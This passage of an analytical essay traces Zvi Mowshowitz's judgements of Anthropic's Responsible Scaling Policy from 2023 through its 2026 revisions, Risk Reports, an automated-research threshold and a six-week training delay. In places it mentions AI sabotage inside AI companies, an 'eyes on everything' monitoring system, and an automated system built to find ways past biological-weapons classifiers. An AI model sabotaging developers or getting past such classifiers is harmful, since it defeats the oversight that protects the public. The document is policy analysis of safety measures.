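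Mowshowitz did not share Campos's expectation that RSPs would do harm by default. He was closer to Karnofsky, whose *We're Not Ready* (2023) he summarized in seven points. He agreed with five: very powerful AI might arrive soon, the world was not ready for it, a worldwide pause would be best, no such pause was available, and people might mistake RSPs for a sufficient answer. He was somewhat more hopeful than Karnofsky about eventually getting a full pause, but thought it highly unlikely within a few years.

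Mowshowitz and Karnofsky differed over partial pauses, which Karnofsky feared might backfire. Mowshowitz agreed that they could, but expected even fairly flawed attempts to do more good than harm, partly because they might develop into something better. He also doubted that RSPs were a "robustly good compromise". He thought a compromise was good only if it produced good results, and quoted a commenter, aysja, who would not negotiate with a would-be killer over how many limbs to lose. He would be delighted if all the developers that mattered adopted policies that really would make them stop in time, but he thought a policy whose tests reliably missed the warning signs would be worth little, however many people could agree on it.

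### Regulation and what Anthropic said in public

Mowshowitz thought the decisive question was the one Christiano had identified, whether RSPs make good regulation easier or harder to get. If governments learned what good rules look like from companies' experience with RSPs, the policies were worth having despite their name, and Anthropic's was "a large positive step". But the damage would probably outweigh any good the policies did inside the companies if governments took them as a substitute for regulation.

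Karnofsky thought the risk of the second possibility was fairly low. He argued that where the public strongly supports regulation, governments will treat the industry's rules as a minimum, and that where it does not, getting companies to agree to conditional pauses is a major gain. His argument takes the level of political support as given, but Mowshowitz worried that the policies would change it. An official who believes that companies have already done something reasonable may see less reason to act.

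Mowshowitz cared so much about Anthropic's public statements because the same RSP could help or hurt regulation, depending on what officials believed it was for. He wrote that he would be excited to see companies adopt even "seriously flawed" RSPs if they made clear that these were a stopgap and much stronger measures had to follow. He complained that Anthropic and others had instead made people who wanted stronger measures look extreme and unreasonable, although polls showed that most of the public agreed with those people.

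Mowshowitz's complaint was only partly justified by December. METR had revised its page in October to make clear that it did not intend RSPs to replace regulation. When Mowshowitz made the complaint, he quoted no statement by Anthropic attacking the campaigners. But Anthropic had offered its policy to policymakers in September without asking them for any regulation, so he was right about what the company had left unsaid.

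Amodei's remarks at the UK summit supplied much of what was missing. He told governments that RSPs were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He did not want them to write Anthropic's policy into law as it stood, because it was a first attempt and almost certainly imperfect. Companies would learn by applying such policies, and governments could then use the best parts to build testing and auditing regimes with real oversight. The philosopher Toby Ord commented that much of the criticism had treated RSPs as substitutes for regulation, which could be empty promises, and that the case for them as prototypes was much stronger.

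Mowshowitz called Amodei's remarks "a huge step in the right direction". He expected them to relieve much of the anxiety if Anthropic said the same thing consistently, including in the policy itself. If Anthropic also defined ASL-4 well, with conditions on training that went beyond security, he would think the whole development "pretty great". But the remarks could not settle his main question, because governments would decide what to do with the prototype. Amodei also did not tell governments what should happen if no company could show that its next model was safe. A commenter on the published transcript wanted Amodei to say that this might require a long pause.

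### A costly signal and cheap talk

Mowshowitz ranked OpenAI clearly second to Anthropic, because it had been very cautious about releasing GPT-4 but had now made no commitments. Google DeepMind ranked below OpenAI, with a vague policy that he thought dealt only with misuse. He found little of substance from Amazon, Microsoft or Inflection, and was harshest on Meta, which would not promise to keep the weights of even a very capable model private.

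Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's policy would be a strong first step if the company renamed it and described it honestly. Even without those changes, he considered it "a costly signal" and something to build on. Yet he ended the post by writing that the companies' statements were "ultimately all cheap talk" until the companies, above all OpenAI and Anthropic, delivered what they still owed and made those statements binding.

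Taken literally, these judgements contradict each other. A costly signal requires a sacrifice that someone insincere would be unlikely to make, while cheap talk requires none. Anthropic had spent money on security and accepted limits on what it could release. Amodei had spent 10–20% of his working time on the policy for three months, and one of his co-founders had spent half. Earlier in the same post, Mowshowitz wrote that people should not dismiss this effort as cheap talk.

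The two judgements are easier to reconcile if they apply to different promises. Anthropic had spent money and time on its security and release commitments, but almost none on its promise to work out when an ASL-4 model would be too dangerous to train, which was the promise Mowshowitz cared about most. The spending was good evidence that Anthropic's leaders meant what they wrote in 2023, but Mowshowitz had set out to judge what the policy would be worth to someone who did not trust the company. He concluded that, for the most dangerous models, it was worth very little until Anthropic wrote the missing rules.

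## What became of the commitments and how Zvi judged them in 2026

Anthropic never finished the rules that Mowshowitz was waiting for. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and when it replaced the policy nine months later, it described the higher levels as still "largely undefined".

Anthropic had filled in part of the gap in March 2025, when version 2.1 of the policy set two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up scaling. If a model reached the lower threshold, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that named the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explained how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic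 determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell short of that threshold. It admitted that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, and two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy.

### Did the old rules bind?

The ASL-3 episode is the best evidence that they did. To meet its own standard for release, Anthropic built classifiers, separate models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers, and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to do this. It often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, and in those cases it put the safeguards in place as a precaution. Mowshowitz had feared in 2023 that companies would instead explain alarms away.

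In other cases, Anthropic changed the rules as they became constraining. Its review of the first year reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step. It had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without amending the policy, which was ambiguous about whether it had to. Version 2.0, in October 2024, doubled the interval between tests to six months. These are small matters. Version 2.2 is more awkward because it took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards. It narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, where the previous text had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but Mowshowitz had wanted outside oversight to prevent a company from loosening a rule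 on its own authority just as the rule came into force.

The security commitments do not seem to have led to a pause. By April 2026, the prediction market that came out of Hubinger and Habryka's 2023 argument had fallen to about 0%. Anthropic wrote that it had met the ASL-3 requirements "at reasonable costs", much as Habryka had expected.

### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, dropped that commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. It keeps the ASL-3 safeguards but stops using safety levels for more dangerous models. For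 those, it recommends a standard of a "strong argument" that the developer has the risk under control. That standard covers four dangers: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of such weapons, sabotage by AI systems inside AI companies, and automated research.

Four things took the place of the old commitment:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals on which it will grade itself, "rather than being hard commitments".
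- Every three to six months a Risk Report describes what the models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. A new release, or a significant internal model, requires an update.
- Outside experts must review a Risk Report in certain circumstances, with little or nothing redacted. Anthropic said its models of February 2026 did not yet require this. Since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review, and it has to approve the reviewers.
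- An appendix makes some commitments depend on competitors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, set out how he read the terms on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | To have a strong argument for safety |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | To match them or do better |
| A competitor's standards are higher than Anthropic's | To try to meet them, without a promise to succeed |
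| A close competitor has weaker measures | Nothing specific |

He thought the last row was the most likely situation. Anthropic may also rarely qualify for the first row, since its chief executive wrote in November that leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

Version 2 also had an escape clause, section 7.1.7, descended from what Campos called the White Knight Clause. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own model would then add little to the danger. In return, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Under the new terms, Anthropic can cross a threshold before any rival does, even where its own contribution to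 the risk is large, unless its lead or its rivals' conduct triggers one of the commitments. The new terms partly compensate by requiring both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report if a decision to proceed rests heavily on the argument that others are already creating the risk.

Anthropic has since revised the text four times. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not require it to. The newest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and keeps the appendix on competitors.

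### The case for giving up the promise

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put protections in place while others went ahead without them, the world could end up less safe. It also thought some of the higher requirements might be impossible for a company acting alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that the strictest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic said it had rejected the option of defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, because that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

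That is a respectable reason for being open about the change, but an odd one for dropping the pause. Hubinger's plan depended on a requirement that a company might be unable to meet, and Anthropic withdrew the commitment when it foresaw such a requirement. The argument about rivals is stronger, though Anthropic already knew about rivals in 2023, and the argument is weakest where Anthropic itself is setting the pace.

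Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, had pushed for the rewrite. He argued that binding rules had helped in some places and distorted safety work in others. Nobody knew enough to choose such rules years in advance, he said, and Anthropic had sometimes chosen badly and regretted it. He thought the new Risk Reports should be more honest and complete because no finding in them automatically blocks a release. This is a good point, since people have a reason to shade a finding that would stop a launch. Karnofsky also thought the new policy kept what had been useful in the old one, including the pressure to build safeguards and the chance to try out practices that others could copy.

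Some evidence supports him on the pressure. By April Anthropic had launched the unconventional security research projects it had promised. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October it completed another goal nearly three months early, an automated system for finding ways past its own biological-weapons classifiers. The system had to match the combined findings of outside participants in its bug bounty, and Anthropic had set the goal with only "moderate confidence" of reaching it. Non-binding targets can evidently motivate work. These examples are weaker evidence of what happens when a target conflicts with a release, because Anthropic could reach these targets by spending money and effort.

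Karnofsky was frank about that conflict. According to Mowshowitz, he thinks Anthropic should not slow down merely because it cannot prevent its weights from being stolen, even for a model past AI R&D-5. But Karnofsky said he had written down, for himself, when he would favour Anthropic pausing alone.

### Broken promises

Mowshowitz answered in two posts at the start of April, one on the broken promises and one on the new document. He thought Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the policy in practice. "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later," he wrote. He did not argue that Anthropic should keep a promise to pause where pausing made no sense, and he said almost nobody did. But people had relied on the promises, some of them in deciding where to work and whom to support, and he thought a company that breaks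 such promises has to lose trust, even if it has good reasons. He reminded readers that Anthropic had also let many people go on believing it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, which it now plainly did.

Karnofsky complained that people had treated the policies as hard commitments, and he saw their anger as another reason to make fewer commitments. Mowshowitz replied that such anger is the only mechanism for enforcing a voluntary promise.

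Hubinger continued to defend what he had said in 2023. He said he had claimed that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. The record partly supports him, since he had conceded at the time that the commitment was weak as a promise to pause scaling. But he had also seen a substantial chance that it would force a pause, and Mowshowitz thought his replies to critics had sounded like attacks on anyone who doubted that Anthropic was bound. Even the claim that the lines were clear has held up poorly. Anthropic now says it found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but the results don't prove that the models are dangerous. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter either, partly because stronger models had appeared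 by the time it finished. Hubinger did say that people should now put less weight on the theory behind RSPs, and Mowshowitz gave him credit for it.

Some LessWrong readers found Anthropic's surprise hard to believe, since critics had called the criteria vague from the start. Another reader asked who had proposed better criteria at the time, and didn't know of anyone. Campos came close in 2023 when he asked for numbers in place of "unlikely", but he had no test that would have produced them.

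Habryka thought the old policy had been unworkable but that breaking it still called for accountability. He argued that if even senior employees such as Hubinger had believed the commitments were strong, Anthropic had benefited enormously from that belief. He added that Karnofsky had always described the commitments as weaker than that. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, supported the new version as an improvement on version 2.2 but felt something like grief for the spirit of the original. He acknowledged that version 1.0 had led readers to expect a much higher bar for changing the commitments than Anthropic applied.

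### Version 3 on its own terms

In the second post, Mowshowitz tried to judge the policy as if nothing had come before it. He concluded that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment", because Anthropic can change the text and decides for itself whether its argument for safety is strong. "If all you have to do is make a self-convincing safety case," he wrote, a company can always do that when enough depends on it. He thought the idea would work even worse as a rule for the industry, because he would not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to assess their own arguments.

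Mowshowitz especially regretted losing the preparations for a pause, such as the financial planning he had praised in 2023. He found nothing like them in version 3, and worried that a company that had not kept itself able to pause would never seriously consider pausing. He also objected that the policy had no fixed test that a model must pass before release. Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks from its list of dangers, although OpenAI and Google still treated them as a core category.

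He liked the first Risk Report better. He agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, and was glad to have the reasoning in one place. But he thought the reasoning rested mostly on what the model could not yet do, and would fail as models improved. He thought Anthropic's plan for automated research was largely "to wing it". The safeguards it listed dealt with theft, misuse and bad inclinations in the model, but not with what he saw as the central danger, that AI might improve itself faster than anyone could check the results.

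He also pledged that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period, at significant cost, he would publicly admit he had been wrong about the company, and he asked readers to remind him to do so.

### The November threshold and the six-week delay

Both judgements were tested within the year. The policy's threshold for automated research is a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI as a substantial cause, so that models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it either observes such a doubling or expects one. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its share listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic did not specify in the filing which models it meant or how much acceleration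 it expected.

METR had already examined the question in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the company's August report. METR, which also had access to a private version, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, the private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. This is better scrutiny than anything the 2023 policy provided, but METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

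Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The company said it was evaluating the implications and would report further. The policy's plans for this point include ambitious security research, systematic checks of the models' alignment, and an "eyes on everything" system that records critical development work and uses AI to search it for threats. The February roadmap had expected automated research to arrive as soon as early 2027. Anthropic declared the threshold met before the roadmap's target dates of January 2027 for moving towards the "eyes on everything" system and July 2027 for a broad improvement in security.

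On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) presents the announcement as a follow-up to his September call for a slowdown.

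Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities during the first 14 days after training it.

This delay is the nearest thing so far to the pause that Mowshowitz had said would prove him wrong, though it is hard to call it extended. It is some evidence against the view that Anthropic would never hold back a training run for safety. The forecaster Eli Lifland, whose group models the pace of AI progress, estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He expected more from the 14-day wait, which might delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing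 to pace the frontier*, was much harsher, calculating that the waits would add up to 84 days over six more generations of models. A LessWrong reader wondered whether the delay was simply the usual gap between training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, still considered the standard of safety that Anthropic hoped others would copy "woefully inadequate".

Anthropic delayed this training run nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. The delay fits what Zvi wrote in April, when he had more hope that a company would take a particular stand now than that it would keep a promise to take one later. He also credited Anthropic with refusing to give in to the Department of War over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

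### Prototype or substitute?

Mowshowitz's main question in 2023 was whether the policies would lead to regulation or replace it. Other companies copied them. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. Anthropic takes some credit for both and probably deserves some, although the British government had also asked for such policies.

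Legislators then followed the companies' approach. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all require developers of the most advanced models to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic said that encouraging this kind of transparency was "exactly what our RSP had set out to do". These laws are some evidence against the fear that voluntary policies would leave governments with no reason to act. But a requirement to publish a framework is much weaker than the requirement to stop that Hubinger had hoped governments would take from RSPs. Anthropic conceded that safety had made little progress at the federal level, and that reaching its thresholds had not produced the agreement about risk it had counted on. Some LessWrong readers replied that Anthropic had hardly tried, and that it should have raised the alarm as soon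 as its models approached a threshold, even if doing so hurt the company.

Campos later reviewed his own post and concluded that his worry about anchoring (that weak early policies would set the terms for later rules) was basically right, and that his push for proper risk management had mostly succeeded. Anthropic's Risk Reports support both conclusions. They set out threats, protections and the remaining risk together, which is close to what he had asked for. But the first report described the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible", which is no easier to quantify than "unlikely" was.

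The new laws may also have given companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz asked whether Anthropic had called its roadmap "public goals" to avoid any risk of violating SB 53 or RAISE. He offered no evidence that it had, and Anthropic meets such requirements through a separate compliance document. Karnofsky had observed that it is much easier for governments to require what companies have already committed to. Mowshowitz used this observation to argue against him, since a company that commits to nothing gives governments less to require.

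Mowshowitz's other complaint in April was that Anthropic kept citing the lack of political will without loudly calling for the rules it said were missing. That complaint has become less fair. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The law would let the government block dangerous releases and training runs, and would make companies wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Amodei also opposed any broad federal ban on stricter state laws, and Mowshowitz strongly agreed. They still disagree about stopping. Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and said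 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.
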